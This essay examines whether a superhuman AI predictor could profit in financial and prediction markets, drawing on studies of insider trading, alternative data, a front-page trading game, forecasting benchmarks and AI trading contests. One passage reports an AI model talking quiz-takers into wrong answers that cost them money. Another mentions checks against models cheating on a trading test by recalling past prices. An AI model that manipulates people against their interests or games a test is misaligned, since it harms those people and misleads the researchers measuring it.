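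Real interest rates have risen since then. The rate on ten-year American bonds, also 1.6% at the end of 2022, was 2.91% on December 2, 2026, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. 10-Year Real Yield Climbs to 2.91%* (2026). Chow and colleagues argue that rates would rise if investors came to expect AI sooner, but this rise is less than half of the 3 points that Cotra's forecasts implied for 30-year rates. It is also within the normal range, since real rates rose by about 2 points in 2022 alone, which Chow and colleagues attributed mainly to inflation, the war in Ukraine and central banks' response.

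The rise in yields in 2026 has similar explanations. Chinn's *Is It Real?* (2026) shows that most of the rise in ten-year yields between February and September was in real rates, not expected inflation. In three models described in EconoTimes' *Models Point to Rate Expectations Behind Much of Treasury Yield Rise* (2026), much of the year's rise comes from higher expected short-term rates, which central banks largely control. In November, traders expected both the Federal Reserve and the European Central Bank to raise rates, according to Morningstar's *Treasury Yields Fall, German Bunds' Tick Higher* (2026). Heavy spending on AI could be one reason for those expectations, so the models don't rule out a role for AI.

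Market prices published with *10-Year TIPS Now Yield 2.95% Above Inflation* (Lange, 2026) put the Nasdaq 100, an index dominated by technology companies, at 26,887 in early December 2026. That is about two and a half times its level at the end of 2022. Over the same four years, the rise in real rates would have cut the price of a ten-year inflation-linked bond by roughly 12%, and a short seller would have had to pay the interest on the borrowed bonds. An investor who expected rapid progress in AI would have done far better buying technology shares than betting against bonds.

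These gains don't prove that the market had undervalued AI in 2022, because share prices in 2026 may be wrong. The five largest American technology companies invested $380 billion in 2025 and were expected to spend about twice as much in 2026. Wachter and Wachter calculate in *What Investment Data Implies about the AI Transition* (2026) that these companies risk bankruptcy unless their profits grow to match this spending. Investors may need years to learn whether profits will grow that much.

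### The cost of waiting

Waiting lowers the yearly return even when a forecast is certain to come true. Suppose a share must rise 30%, on top of its normal return, to reach its proper value. If the gap closes within a year, the buyer gains an extra 30%. If it takes ten years, the extra gain is 1.30^(1/10) − 1, or about 2.7% a year. The table gives the extra yearly return for errors of different sizes.

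| Rise needed | Closes in 1 year | 3 years | 5 years | 10 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10% | 3.2% | 1.9% | 1.0% |
| 30% | 30% | 9.1% | 5.4% | 2.7% |
| 100% | 100% | 26% | 15% | 7.2% |

A trader who buys a share at half its proper value, but has to wait ten years for the price to correct, earns less than one who each year finds a 10% error that closes within the year. The mispricing may also grow before it corrects. A trader who sells a share short at $130 because it is worth $100 will lose more than half the value of the bet if the price reaches $200, and lenders may demand their money before the price falls.

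Borrowing to make the bet larger helps very little. With an extra return of 2.7% and a volatility of 15%, money grows fastest if the trader bets about 1.2 times their wealth, which adds only 1.6% a year to long-run growth. A much larger bet would slow growth.

Mispricings that take years to correct are therefore a poor way for a predictor with little money to become rich. They matter more to a predictor that is already rich, because it can invest only limited sums in short-lived mispricings, as the Medallion fund's cap of about $10 billion suggests. It can invest far more when a whole industry or market is mispriced. An extra 2.7% a year on $1 trillion is $27 billion a year.

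### Forecasting when others will change their minds

A trader profits from a mispricing when other investors correct it, so a trader who can predict when they will do so doesn't have to wait the whole ten years. If the 30% error persists for nine years and disappears in the tenth, a trader who buys at the start of the tenth year earns the full 30% in one year and can use the money elsewhere for the first nine.

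DellaVigna and Pollet's results suggest that such timing is sometimes possible. If investors look five years ahead, in 2005 they will start to notice the coming extra demand for school buses. A trader who knows this can buy shortly before then and sell a year later, long before the children are old enough to need a bus. The trader has to predict both the demand and how far ahead other investors look.

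Most corrections have no such timetable, but even a rough forecast of the date would be valuable. If a 30% mispricing has a 10% chance of disappearing in any given year, the expected gain from trading on it is about 3% a year. If a predictor can recognize a year in which the chance is 50%, the expected gain that year is 15%.

A long-term forecast also has consequences that appear sooner. Suppose the market expects a company's profits to grow by 50% in five years, while the predictor expects them to double. If growth is steady, the predictor should expect next year's profits to be about 6% higher than the market does. It can make money when the company reports those profits, and it can check its reasoning after one year instead of five. Investors in AI companies gained this way as chip sales grew, without waiting for AI to transform the economy.

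Predicting changes of opinion has its own limits. Investors may change their minds because of an election or a bank failure that nobody could have foreseen. Also, if many traders learn to anticipate the same correction, they will buy earlier and earlier, until the price reflects the distant facts as soon as they are public.

The predictor could also try to speed up the correction by buying the shares and then publishing its reasons. Other investors can check an argument about birth rates in a few days, so they would not need a century of results to believe it. This works only for errors that people can recognize once someone has explained them. If no human could follow the argument, the predictor would have to wait for events to prove it right.

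## Private data and advance knowledge of the news

Most of the evidence for market efficiency concerns public information, and few economists believe that prices reflect all private information, as Fama's strong form requires. A superhuman predictor could therefore make a lot of money from private information without contradicting the main tests of efficiency. It is less clear how much of that profit would come from intelligence and how much from access to the data. Even a trader who knew tomorrow's news would have to work out how prices would respond to it.

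### What company insiders earn

American directors and senior managers may trade their own company's shares if they report the trades and don't trade on important secrets. In a 2003 study, Leslie Jeng, Andrew Metrick and Richard Zeckhauser found that insiders' purchases earned an alpha of more than 6% a year. Their sales earned no significant alpha, probably because insiders often sell for reasons unrelated to the company's prospects, such as to buy a house.

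These profits are a poor measure of what secrets are worth. Many companies let insiders trade only shortly after an earnings announcement, when outsiders know almost as much as insiders do. An insider who buys then may have no secret and may just see that other investors have misread the published figures.

Measured returns from illegal trading are much higher. In a 2017 study of American prosecutions, Kenneth Ahern found that people who traded on inside tips earned an average of 35% in 21 days. But prosecutors are more likely to notice and pursue the most profitable trades, so the average tip probably earned less.

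### Stolen earnings releases

A better test comes from a group of traders who obtained stolen earnings releases several hours before publication, between 2010 and 2015. Akey, Grégoire and Martineau (2019), in *Price Revelation from Insider Trading*, used the case to measure how much of the private information reached prices. The traders could read only some companies' releases at any one time, so the researchers could compare those releases with the ones the traders couldn't read. The full sample contained 43,991 announcements.

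The traders together made more than $100 million, including over $1 million in two days on each of several announcements. Akey and colleagues contrast this with ordinary inside trades, most of which earn little money. Many of the traders were relatives or friends of the thieves and used personal brokerage accounts, so they profited without a professional firm's speed or equipment.

Their trading moved prices, but not very far. When the traders had access to a company's release, the share price reflected about 15% of the earnings surprise before publication. Companies with the best fifth of surprises then gained about 2.2% more overnight than companies with middling ones, compared with 2.6% more without the theft. Share prices in the afternoon before publication also predicted the surprise almost three times as well, while prices in the morning, before most releases had reached the thieves,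 predicted it no better than usual.

The 15% is an average over all the releases the traders could have read, including many they probably ignored. Akey and colleagues used court documents to identify 385 announcements that the group traded on, and prices moved considerably further before those. Still, most of the news stayed out of prices until the companies published it, so these markets were not strong-form efficient.

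Other traders seem to have noticed the unusual orders. On afternoons when the group had access, a rise in trading by individuals came with a larger rise in professional trading than at other times, and total volume in some shares grew by more than the group could have bought or sold. Akey and colleagues suggest that professionals detected the orders and traded in the same direction. Dealers also responded to the group's trades by widening the gap between their buying and selling prices, according to the final version of the study.

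A superhuman predictor could gain or lose from this sort of detection. It might be better than today's professionals at inferring other people's secrets from the pattern of their orders. But its own orders would also reveal information, and rivals who learned to recognize them could copy its trades without understanding the reasons for them.

### Satellite images and card payments

Some private data is legal to buy. Companies photograph retailers' car parks from satellites, count the cars and sell the counts to investment funds. More cars usually mean more customers, so a fund can estimate a retailer's quarterly sales before the retailer reports them. Zsolt Katona and colleagues studied such counts for 44 large American retailers and about 67,000 of their shops. Buying shares in retailers whose car parks had become busier and shorting those whose car parks had emptied earned 4% to 5% in the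 three days around earnings announcements. Share prices did not reflect the counts until the retailers reported, even though some funds already had the data.

Card payments reveal sales more directly. Two analysts at the bank Capital One searched its records of customers' purchases from at least 170 companies and traded before those companies announced their earnings. According to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the American market regulator, they turned about $147,000 into $2.8 million in three years. That is an average return of about 170% a year. The SEC charged them with insider trading because the records were confidential and belonged to their employer.

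The analysts' return probably overstates what traders could earn from such data on a larger scale. They started with a small sum and traded options, which magnify both gains and losses. The SEC brought the case because the profits were so unusual, and analysts who tried the same thing and lost money would have attracted less attention. Even so, their success shows that records of ordinary purchases can predict company earnings well enough to make trading on them very profitable.

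A trader can also infer secrets from public information. In April 2019 the research firm Gordon Haskett noticed in flight records that a jet belonging to Occidental Petroleum had flown to Omaha, where Warren Buffett's company Berkshire Hathaway is based. Within days, Berkshire agreed to invest $10 billion to help Occidental buy a rival, Anadarko. The flight was public, but somebody had to see why it mattered. A machine that followed every company jet, job advertisement and building permit could look for such clues continuously, though most would mean nothing.

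### Learning the result of a drug trial early

Some people who expect AI to beat the market imagine an AI with access to data held by Google, Facebook or the US National Security Agency. It would work out which users were taking part in a drug trial, see how they were doing, and trade before the drug company announced the result. They argue that no trader can do this with current tools, so competition has not eliminated the opportunity for profit.

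Trials usually hide from patients whether they are taking the drug or a placebo, but an observer might be able to tell whether the drug works without knowing who is taking it. Suppose half the patients take the drug, and 40% of those on the placebo improve. If the drug has no effect, 40% of all patients will improve. If it works, and 60% of those taking it improve, the overall figure will be 50%. A machine that followed 100 patients could guess that the drug works whenever more than 45 of them improved, and it would be right about 84% of the time.

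If approval depends entirely on the trial, the machine would value the $50 share in the drug maker example at either $56.80 or $43.20. It would not need to understand any pharmacology to gain slightly more than the trader who put the chance of approval at 80%.

The calculation assumes that the machine knows the placebo rate. If 50% of this trial's patients would have improved on a placebo, the machine would probably conclude that a useless drug works. Many trials also measure things that leave few traces online, such as blood pressure or tumour size. The method would work best for conditions whose symptoms people search for and write about.

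### What the law allows

American law does not require traders to have equal information. The Supreme Court ruled in 1980 that having an important secret does not alone oblige a trader to reveal it or stay out of the market. In 1997 it confirmed that people break the law if they trade on a secret in breach of a duty to whoever entrusted them with it. A fund may therefore photograph a car park and trade on the number of cars, but a bank's employee may not trade on the bank's confidential records. European rules are stricter and can apply to anyone who has inside information and should know that it is, although they allow research based on public data.

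By these standards, reading patients' public posts about a trial would probably be legal in the United States. An internet company that traded on its users' private messages would face much greater legal problems, including under privacy law. In 2021 the data company App Annie and one of its founders agreed to pay more than $10 million to settle SEC securities fraud charges. The SEC said the company had promised app makers it would use their confidential figures only in combined, anonymous form, but had used them in other ways to improve estimates it sold to trading firms.

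These rules limit what a predictor's owner could legally earn, but they don't affect how predictable future prices are. They might also restrict a predictor that used only public information. An owner who kept buying shares just before good news would probably attract an investigation, and might struggle to prove that the machine had no inside information.

### Does the profit come from access or intelligence?

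The stolen releases were valuable mainly because other people didn't have them. Anyone who can read an earnings report can see when profits are far above analysts' forecasts. A superhuman predictor with the same releases would have chosen its trades better, but ordinary people made over $100 million from them. Their profits aren't evidence either way about whether the predictor could make money using only public information.

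In other cases, access and intelligence are harder to separate. *Trading ahead of barbarians' arrival at the gate* examines company insiders who trade before activist investors reveal that they have been buying the company's shares. The insiders have no direct knowledge of the activists' plans, but they know their own company well enough to interpret unusual trading that everybody can see. Their private knowledge helps them draw better conclusions from public data, and a predictor that understood the company equally well from outside might draw the same ones.

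Bank analysts' reports for investors can be used to estimate what this kind of understanding is worth. Lv (2024), in *The Value of Information from Sell-side Analysts*, used a language model to turn the text of reports on America's 100 or so largest listed companies into lists of numbers. Together with the analysts' numerical forecasts, the text explained about 12% of the variation in share returns over the three days around publication. Lv estimated that, for an average company in this group, a trader who had the reports two days early could make $0.47 million from each day's reports, or $6.89 million a year. For 100 companies, that is almost $700 million a year.

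The estimate applies equally to a trader who gets the reports early and one who independently reaches the same conclusions. Analysts write most of their reports from public information, so a machine that could do their work two days sooner would not need private access. But analysts often write in response to events. If a company issues a profit warning on Tuesday and a report explains it on Wednesday, even the most intelligent machine could not have written that report on Monday. Lv allows for earnings surprises and for what managers say in calls with investors, but some of the estimated value may still come from other news that nobody could have predicted.

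The clearest way to isolate the effect of intelligence is to give several traders the same advance information and compare their results. Elm Wealth, an investment firm, did this with newspaper front pages. An older study of how much advance knowledge can be worth makes its results easier to interpret.

### A year's notice of company earnings

The older study, Ball and Brown's *An Empirical Evaluation of Accounting Income Numbers* (1968), was also the first to document price drift after earnings announcements. Ball and Brown calculated what a trader would gain by knowing, a year before a company's annual report, whether its earnings would be better or worse than expected. They used 261 companies' reports for 1957 to 1965. Their imaginary trader bought the shares of companies with good news coming, sold short those with bad news, and held each position until the month of the report.

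By putting the same amount into every share, the trader would have earned about 8% more than the shares' normal relationship with the market implied. The textbook chapter *Ball and Brown (1968)* compares this knowledge to the help of a genie who reveals whether earnings will rise or fall, but not by how much. Knowing the size of each change as well would be worth more.

Ball and Brown also calculated what a trader would earn by knowing about prices instead of earnings. All these figures exclude trading costs.

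| What the trader knows a year ahead | Gain over the year |
|---|---|
| Whether earnings will be better or worse than expected | 8% |
| Whether the share will beat or trail its normal return over the year | 16.5% |
| Whether it will do so in each separate month | 73% |

Always knowing which way earnings would move was therefore worth about half as much as always knowing which way the share price would move that year. If large and small price moves were equally easy to predict, the trader who knew about earnings would have been right about the direction of the share price roughly three times in four.

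A trader who knows the future could earn the 8% gain at low risk, because it is an average over hundreds of companies. The figures imply that a typical position had a volatility of about 19%. If 261 such positions were independent, the portfolio's volatility would be about 1.2% and its Sharpe ratio nearly 7. With a correlation of just 0.02 between any two positions, the ratio would fall to 2.8, which is still several times that of the market as a whole. The trader could also borrow to increase the gain.

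The value of this knowledge depends on having it early. By the month of the report, prices already reflected 85–90% of the information in annual earnings. *Ball and Brown (1968) After Five Decades* (Ball and Brown, 2019) repeated the work with daily American data from 1971 to 2017. Companies with good news outperformed those with bad news by 27.9% in the 360 days before the announcement, 1.2% on the day and 2.2% in the following 180 days. The same pattern appeared in 16 other countries.

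Prices move so early because much of the news comes out during the year, in quarterly reports and other announcements. Some of that news depends on events nobody could have predicted a year ahead, such as a factory fire, so no real forecaster could use this method to earn the 8% that a perfect forecast of the direction of earnings would have earned. But a predictor that foresaw even part of each year's earnings news could profit as other investors gradually learned it.

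### A day's notice of the front page

The writer Nassim Nicholas Taleb suggested that an investor who received the next day's news 24 hours early would be bankrupt within a year. Elm Wealth's *When a Crystal Ball Isn’t Enough to Make You Rich* (2024) describes a test of this idea. In November 2023 the firm gave $50 each to 118 young adults trained in finance, most of them graduate students at selective American universities. The players saw front pages of the *Wall Street Journal* from 15 days between 2008 and 2022, with all market prices blacked out. They could bet on or against the S&P 500 index and 30-year government bonds at the closing prices before the reported events, then exit at the next day's closing prices.

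About half the players lost money, and one in six went bust. The average player finished with $51.62, a gain of just 3.2%. Players were right about the direction of the market on 51.5% of their trades (56% for bonds and 48% for shares).

Players also hurt their results by betting too much. They could stake up to 50 times their money on each market, and at that size a 2% price move the wrong way loses everything. On about 30% of the days when they traded, players staked more than 20 times their money in total. Elm Wealth calculates that steady stakes of six times their money on shares and eight times on bonds would have earned an average of 10%, with nobody going bust. Better bet sizing would have prevented disasters, but the players would still have needed better predictions to get rich.

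Five experienced traders, including the founder of a large hedge fund, played the same game. They were right 63% of the time and more than doubled their money on average, and none lost money. They skipped about a third of the opportunities and bet heavily on others. Everyone had the same front pages, so the experts' advantage came from skill in reading the news and in choosing how much to bet. Some of it may have been luck, since there were only five of them.

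The game may understate how well the students could have done with advance news. It covered only two very large markets, and Elm Wealth notes that players might have done much better with news about single companies. Some players also said they needed to know what investors had been worrying about at the time. On the other hand, the front pages may have hinted at market moves even without the prices. Journalists often describe an employment report as "weak" because bond prices rose after it.

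### The same test with AI models

Bell, Haghani and White (2026), in *Do AIs Make Good Traders, and Do They Make Good Traders Better?*, gave the game to leading AI models. Each model played ten rounds with the text of the same 15 front pages. The high-reasoning version of Anthropic's Claude did best, calling the direction correctly 67.9% of the time. The table compares the high-reasoning models with the people. Its third column gives the R-squared that would produce each success rate if returns were normally distributed.

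| Player | Direction correct | Equivalent R-squared | Average change in money |
|---|---|---|---|
| 118 people trained in finance | 51.5% | 0.2% | +3% |
| Five experienced traders | 63% | 16% | +130% |
| Claude | 67.9% | 28% | +234% |
| ChatGPT | 62.6% | 15% | +176% |
| Gemini | 55.3% | 3% | −47% |

Gemini was right more often than not but lost money because it bet far too much. Bell and colleagues found that all the standard models took excessive risks too, although they could explain how to size bets correctly when asked about coin flips. After reading the firm's book on bet sizing, the models bet much less, but their predictions did not improve.

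Claude's Sharpe ratio was 0.50 a day. If similar news came on every trading day and Claude read it equally well, the annual ratio would be

0.50 × √252 ≈ 7.9

At a volatility of 15% a year, a trader with that ratio would earn almost 120% a year above the safe rate on average. The S&P 500 and American government bonds are also among the easiest assets to trade in large amounts, so the limit on profits would be much higher than for a strategy that trades small companies' shares.

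But such news doesn't come every day. All 15 days came from the more volatile half of trading days, and ten of them had an American employment report or an announcement from the Federal Reserve. The government publishes 12 employment reports a year, and the Federal Reserve normally holds eight scheduled meetings. If Claude could use its advantage only on those 20 days, its annual ratio would be 0.50 × √20, or about 2.2, which would still be excellent.

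The estimate is also imprecise. The ten runs cover the same 15 days, and a model tends to make similar bets each time, so they provide less evidence than 150 different days would. With 15 days of data, the standard error of the daily ratio is about 0.27, so the true value could easily be close to zero or close to 1. Claude was also the best of several models, so its result probably overstates its skill.

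Memory is another possible explanation, because the models' training data probably included accounts of how markets moved on many of these days. Bell and colleagues told the models to use only general knowledge and reasoning, and monitored most models' written reasoning for signs of cheating. Such precautions can't rule out memory, either here or in the tests of language models on old news.

The standard models' bets suggest that they were not simply recalling prices, because some of the bets were badly wrong. When shares fell 1.25% one day, all four standard models had bet on a rise in every round. When shares rose 2.70% on another day, the standard version of Claude had bet on a fall in all ten rounds, staking 8 to 12 times its money. But the high-reasoning version of Claude was a newer model and may have memorized more. A test on front pages published after a model's training ended would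 rule out recall.

### Why knowing the event is not enough

A market price already includes what traders expect to happen, so it responds to the difference between the news and their expectations. In a simple form,

price change = b × (A − E) + u

where A is the announced figure, E is what traders expected, b is how strongly the price responds to a surprise, and u is the effect of everything else that happens that day. Someone who sees tomorrow's newspaper may learn A exactly and still not know the other three.

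Suppose the newspaper reports that employers added 200,000 jobs last month. If traders expected 150,000, the economy is stronger than they thought, but if they expected 250,000, it is weaker. Bond prices usually fall on signs of a stronger economy because interest rates are then likely to rise. Share prices can move either way, since a stronger economy raises profits but higher interest rates make those profits worth less today. Investors care more about profits in some periods and more about interest rates in others, so b can change sign for shares.

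The results of the front-page game fit this explanation. The five experienced traders were right on 71% of their bond trades but only 56% of their share trades, and the students also did better with bonds.

Even the traders with stolen earnings releases had trouble predicting reactions. *The Signal Quality of Earnings Announcements* (Xie, 2020) found that they made large profits overall but had only mixed success in choosing which announcements to trade. According to TEBI's *Even knowing the future wouldn’t help much* (2024), only about a third of their trades were in the 10% of shares that went on to rise most or the 10% that fell most, compared with the fifth expected from random choices. They also favoured shares that were easy to trade, so they probably passed over some of the biggest movers deliberately. But a good earnings report can still disappoint investors who had hoped for more,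 or who are focused on the company's plans for next year.

Better prediction of reactions would be worth far more than the best AI's result in the front-page game. If daily returns are normally distributed, a trader who always knew the direction of a single market would have a Sharpe ratio of about 1.3 a day, or 21 a year. Claude, given the news in advance, had a ratio of 0.50 from two markets. A superhuman predictor might come closer to the maximum by learning what other traders expect and how they respond. To reach it, the predictor would also have to foresee every other event that moved prices that day.

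How easily a trader can predict the price reaction from the event also depends on the kind of news. In a takeover, a buyer might offer $30 in cash for each share of a company trading at $20. If the deal seems likely to go through, the share price will jump to nearly $30 on the announcement, so anyone who knew of the offer in advance would also know roughly what the price would do. Many of the tips in Ahern's study concerned takeovers, which helps to explain gains as large as 35% in three weeks. A trader who holds a prediction market contract to the end only has to forecast the event, because the event determines the payout. A predictor that was good at forecasting events but poor at forecasting investors' reactions would therefore do best with prediction markets and news such as takeovers.

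## How AI forecasters compare with people and with market prices

Most public evidence on how well AI systems forecast comes from prediction markets and forecasting tournaments. The best systems closed most of their gap with the best human forecasters between mid-2025 and early 2026, and they now forecast public events about as accurately. No known system is clearly above human level, so nobody has publicly tested a forecaster of that kind against a market. A trader needs to do better than the best people, because the price may be more accurate than any person, and a forecast only slightly better than the price will not cover the cost of trading.

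### Scoring a probability

Many comparisons use the Brier score, the average squared error of a forecaster's probabilities, so a lower score is better. Suppose a forecaster gives the drug maker an 80% chance of approval. The squared error is (1 − 0.8)² = 0.04 if the regulator approves the drug and (0 − 0.8)² = 0.64 if it refuses. If the true chance is 80%, the forecaster scores 0.8 × 0.04 + 0.2 × 0.64 = 0.16 on average. A market price of 50% scores 0.25 either way.

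The forecaster beats the price by 0.09, which is the square of the 30-point gap between them. The same relationship holds on average for any well-calibrated forecaster who has already taken the price into account:

price's score − forecaster's score = average of (p − m)²

Here p is the forecaster's probability and m is the market's. A lead of 0.01 therefore means that the forecaster typically disagrees with the price by 10 percentage points. A trader with that lead who bought a contract for 50 cents could expect it to be worth about 60 cents.

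### AI against the best people

ForecastBench, an ongoing test run by the Forecasting Research Institute, asks 500 questions in each round. Half come from data series such as share prices and economic statistics, and half from forecasting platforms. Epoch AI points out that the models cannot have memorized the answers, because nobody knows them when the models reply.

The Forecasting Research Institute reported in July 2026, in *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*, that several AI systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters, people with outstanding forecasting records. The leading system, from Cassi AI, breaks each question into smaller ones, searches for recent news and combines the forecasts of several models. It was the first named AI system to rank above the superforecasters' median forecast on the questions from forecasting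 platforms.

The human forecasts in this comparison date from July 2024, when 39 superforecasters answered one set of questions. AI systems answered different questions later, and a statistical adjustment links the two sets of results. Good Judgment objects in *Not So Fast* that this compares improving AI systems with human forecasts that are two years old. Good Judgment has a commercial interest in the comparison because it sells superforecasters' services, but the Forecasting Research Institute also accepts that the adjustment becomes less reliable with time, and it planned a new human round for autumn 2026.

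The forecasting site Metaculus avoids this problem by giving both sides the same questions at about the same time. In spring 2026, Metaculus asked bots 297 questions that it later scored, such as how many vehicles Tesla would deliver in the first quarter. Ten professional forecasters, called Pros, answered 99 of them. The Pros had three days for each question, while the bots had 90 minutes and could not see the Pros' answers. Metaculus chose the ten bots that did best on the other questions and combined their forecasts into one.

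For a yes-or-no question, the bot team's score is

100 × ln(bot team's probability / Pro team's probability)

where both probabilities are for the outcome that occurred. If the bots gave it 60% and the Pros 50%, the bots would score about 18 points. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, gives the scores for every season in which both teams competed. The last column converts each average into the probability that the bots would give to a correct answer when the Pros gave it 50%.

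| Season | Bot team's average score | Bots' probability when Pros gave 50% |
|---|---|---|
| July–September 2024 | −11.3 | 45% |
| October–December 2024 | −8.9 | 46% |
| January–March 2025 | −17.7 | 42% |
| April–June 2025 | −20.0 | 41% |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | 49.4% |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | 49.9% |

The Pros' lead in the summer was far too small to distinguish from luck. Its p-value of 0.935 implies a standard error of about 3 points, so the bots' true figure in the last column could be anywhere from about 47% to 53%. Individual people still did slightly better than individual bots. Pros took the top four places on the combined leaderboard and six of the top ten, down from nine in the spring.

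A team of all 274 bots scored −12.08, much worse than the top ten alone. This suggests that the weaker bots made many of the same mistakes, which averaging cannot remove. A market full of mediocre AI traders could have the same weakness.

Bots have also done well in the Metaculus Cup, an open contest. In the spring of 2026, one came third. In July, Metaculus users gave a 15% chance that a bot would win the summer contest, according to Astral Codex Ten. De Neufville (2026) reports in *Tetlock Among the Machines* that by August 20, bots held first place and four other places in the top ten. De Neufville, who works with one of the companies that enter bots, compares these contests to exhibition matches and does not treat them as strict tests.

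### Is the human level a ceiling?

Narayanan and Kapoor predicted that AI would not meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting geopolitical events, and so far their prediction has held. Bots have caught up with the Pros but have not passed them, and the small change between spring and summer 2026 was not statistically significant. But two seasons are too short to show a ceiling, and a steadily improving system would also spend some time near the human level before passing it.

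The same article made a parallel prediction about persuading people to act against their own interests, and early evidence goes against it. In *Large Language Models Are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Human Persuaders* (Schoenegger et al., 2025), people took a quiz that paid them for correct answers. An AI model was better than paid human persuaders at talking them into wrong answers, which cost them money. But the human persuaders were not trained professionals, and persuasion is a different skill from forecasting, so this is only weak evidence against a ceiling on forecasting.

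Forecasts of AI progress provide more direct evidence against a ceiling. Alexander (2026) writes in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* that the best human and AI forecasters have underestimated the speed of AI advances every year. In one of Alexander's examples, from the summer of 2026, they gave AI a 5% chance of solving one of the Millennium Problems, a list of famous open questions in mathematics, by the end of that year. Chance alone should produce errors in both directions, so repeated errors in one direction suggest that the forecasters could have done better. However, a single surprise about the pace of AI can make many forecasts wrong at once, so there may be fewer independent errors than there seem to be.

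AI forecasters made the same mistake as the human forecasters. If investors make it too, technology companies could be mispriced in a way that neither the best human forecasters nor today's AI would notice.

### AI against the market price

AI forecasters have found it harder to beat the market price than to match people. *The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026) compared 527 ForecastBench entries with the market price on the day their forecasts were due. By August 11, 2026, 442 had done significantly worse than the price, and none had done significantly better after a correction for the number of entries tested.

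ForecastBench gives most entrants a market price from ten days before the deadline, so some may have lost to the market only because its later price reflected more recent news. But three-quarters of the systems on the leaderboard did no better than copying the old price would have. Dominus also reports results for the benchmark's own simple models on an index where 100 is perfect and a constant forecast of 50% scores 50. These models scored 51.5 without the price and 68.1 with it, while copying the price would have scored 70.9. Most of their apparent skill on these questions therefore came from the market.

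Vaticinus Research (2026), which builds forecasting systems, reached a similar conclusion in *Frontier LLMs Add Almost No Information Beyond the Market Price*. Using 25 rounds of ForecastBench, it measured how much information the leading general models' forecasts add to the price of a heavily traded contract. They added almost none, and larger models did no better. Dominus describes a *Financial Times* test on Federal Reserve decisions in which AI only matched the market.

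Two entries in Dominus's analysis came close to showing an advantage. The 2024 superforecasters scored 0.0830 on 57 questions, compared with 0.1003 for the price, a lead of 0.017. Cassi's system led by 0.022 on a different set of questions. By the formula above, a well-calibrated system with a lead of 0.022 would typically disagree with the price by 15 percentage points. Even if fees and the gap between buying and selling prices came to three cents a contract, most of the gain would remain.

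There are several reasons not to expect such profits. The 95% confidence interval for Cassi's lead runs from 0.006 to 0.040, so the lead could be very small. It is also probably overstated, because the best of hundreds of entries usually looks better than it is. Dominus treats the result as a fair single test because the Forecasting Research Institute had named Cassi weeks earlier, but the institute named Cassi because it was at the top of the same leaderboard. Finally, much of what ForecastBench counts as a market price is the opinion of a crowd with little at stake. Of the four platforms that supply these questions, only Polymarket trades in real money. Manifold uses play money, and the other two collect forecasts without running a market.

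*LLM-as-a-Prophet* (Yang, Mahns and colleagues, 2025) introduced Prophet Arena, a benchmark designed to compare models with market prices. It gives every model the same background information about events on prediction markets. Paper Notes lists three measures: the Brier score, calibration, and the average return from betting on the model's forecasts. The researchers calculate the same scores for the market's own probabilities.

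The returns can depend heavily on a few lucky bets. In an example from the University of Chicago, OpenAI's o3-mini gave Toronto's football club a 30% chance of winning a match when the market price was 11%. Toronto won, and the bet paid nine times the stake. But if the market's 11% had been right, a bettor would still win about one such bet in nine, so this result is almost no evidence that the model's forecast was more accurate than the market's.

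### Trading with real money

General-purpose AI models have mostly lost money when trading on their own. *Prediction Arena* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) gave six leading models $10,000 each to trade on Kalshi from January 12 to March 9, 2026. Every model lost between 16.0% and 30.8% of its money, and the models that did more research did no better.

The same models lost an average of only 1.1% on Polymarket, where they could search the whole exchange for contracts. On Kalshi, Zhang and colleagues restricted them to 29 series of markets. The freedom to ignore well-priced contracts may have helped on Polymarket. But trading there started four weeks later, so the models traded for half as long, which may also have limited their losses.

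A good forecast can still lead to a bad trade. *Beyond Forecasting* (2026) treats turning a probability into a bet as a separate skill, and tests different trading rules on the same forecasts. Gemini lacked this skill in the front-page game. The Kalshi models made a new decision every 15 to 45 minutes, or at least 1,800 decisions each. At that rate, trading costs can easily wipe out a small advantage.

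The start-up founder who reported turning $35 into $2 million also traded on Kalshi. If that account is accurate, the exchange was efficient relative to general models with simple instructions, but not relative to a specialised system.

The company Nof1 runs a better-known contest, Alpha Arena, in which each model starts with $10,000. Nof1's *Exploring the Limits of Large Language Models as Quant Traders* explains that the models received current and past prices, trading volumes and technical indicators. They received no news, so the contest did not test what language models do best. In the first season, which ended on November 3, 2025, four of the six models lost more than 40% of their money, according to ForkLog's *Four Out of Six AI Models Suffer Losses in Trading Tournament*. Alibaba's Qwen3 Max won with $12,231, and DeepSeek's model came second with $10,489.

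A month later, at the end of the next season, both were down by about 40%. The new winner, xAI's Grok 4.20, gained 12.11% in two weeks, Aigazine reports.

Such reversals are unsurprising in short contests. Over two weeks, a measured annual Sharpe ratio has a standard error of about 5. A trader with an excellent true ratio of 2 would lose money in about a third of two-week periods, and a trader with no skill would make money in half of them. With six entrants, at least one will probably do well by chance.

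Larger trials have not found an advantage either. *What LLM Trading Agents Actually Do in Production* (2026) describes 3,505 AI agents that traded their users' money in 12 minor cryptocurrencies for 21 days. It also describes a later group that traded mainly with simulated money between June and August 2026. Neither group could predict the direction of prices, and the later one lost money. All 3,505 agents used the same model and traded the same coins over the same three weeks, so they provide much less evidence than thousands of independent traders would.

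### Hedge funds that use AI

Hedge funds have a longer record. NBER's *Artificial Intelligence and Hedge Fund Investing* (2026) summarizes a study by Shuang Chen, Clemens Sialm and David Xu, who used strategy descriptions to identify which of 7,896 American hedge funds relied on AI to predict prices and choose trades. Before 2017, these funds beat other hedge funds by about 0.5% a month, or 6% a year. Since then, their advantage has been statistically indistinguishable from zero, even among funds that adopted AI early.

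The AI funds also beat the same managers' other funds by about 0.35% a month, which suggests that the early gains came from the AI strategies rather than from better-run firms.

The decline fits the view that a method makes money until enough rivals have equivalent tools. But the AI funds do not seem to have crowded into the same trades, since the average correlation between two AI funds' returns was 0.021, compared with 0.124 for other funds. Perhaps ordinary funds adopted similar statistical methods without mentioning AI, or some later funds mentioned AI without using it well.

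AI funds were also a small part of the industry, with about $12 billion in 2024. Most of the data come from before language models were good enough to forecast, so the study measures an earlier kind of AI. It shows that having a new tool before other traders do can be profitable for years, and that the advantage can then disappear.

### Weather forecasts as a test case

In the 2025 Atlantic hurricane season, Google DeepMind's AI model predicted the paths of storms more accurately than the US National Hurricane Center's official forecasts. In Google DeepMind's own tests on earlier storms, the model's five-day forecasts were about as accurate as the leading European model's three-and-a-half-day forecasts.

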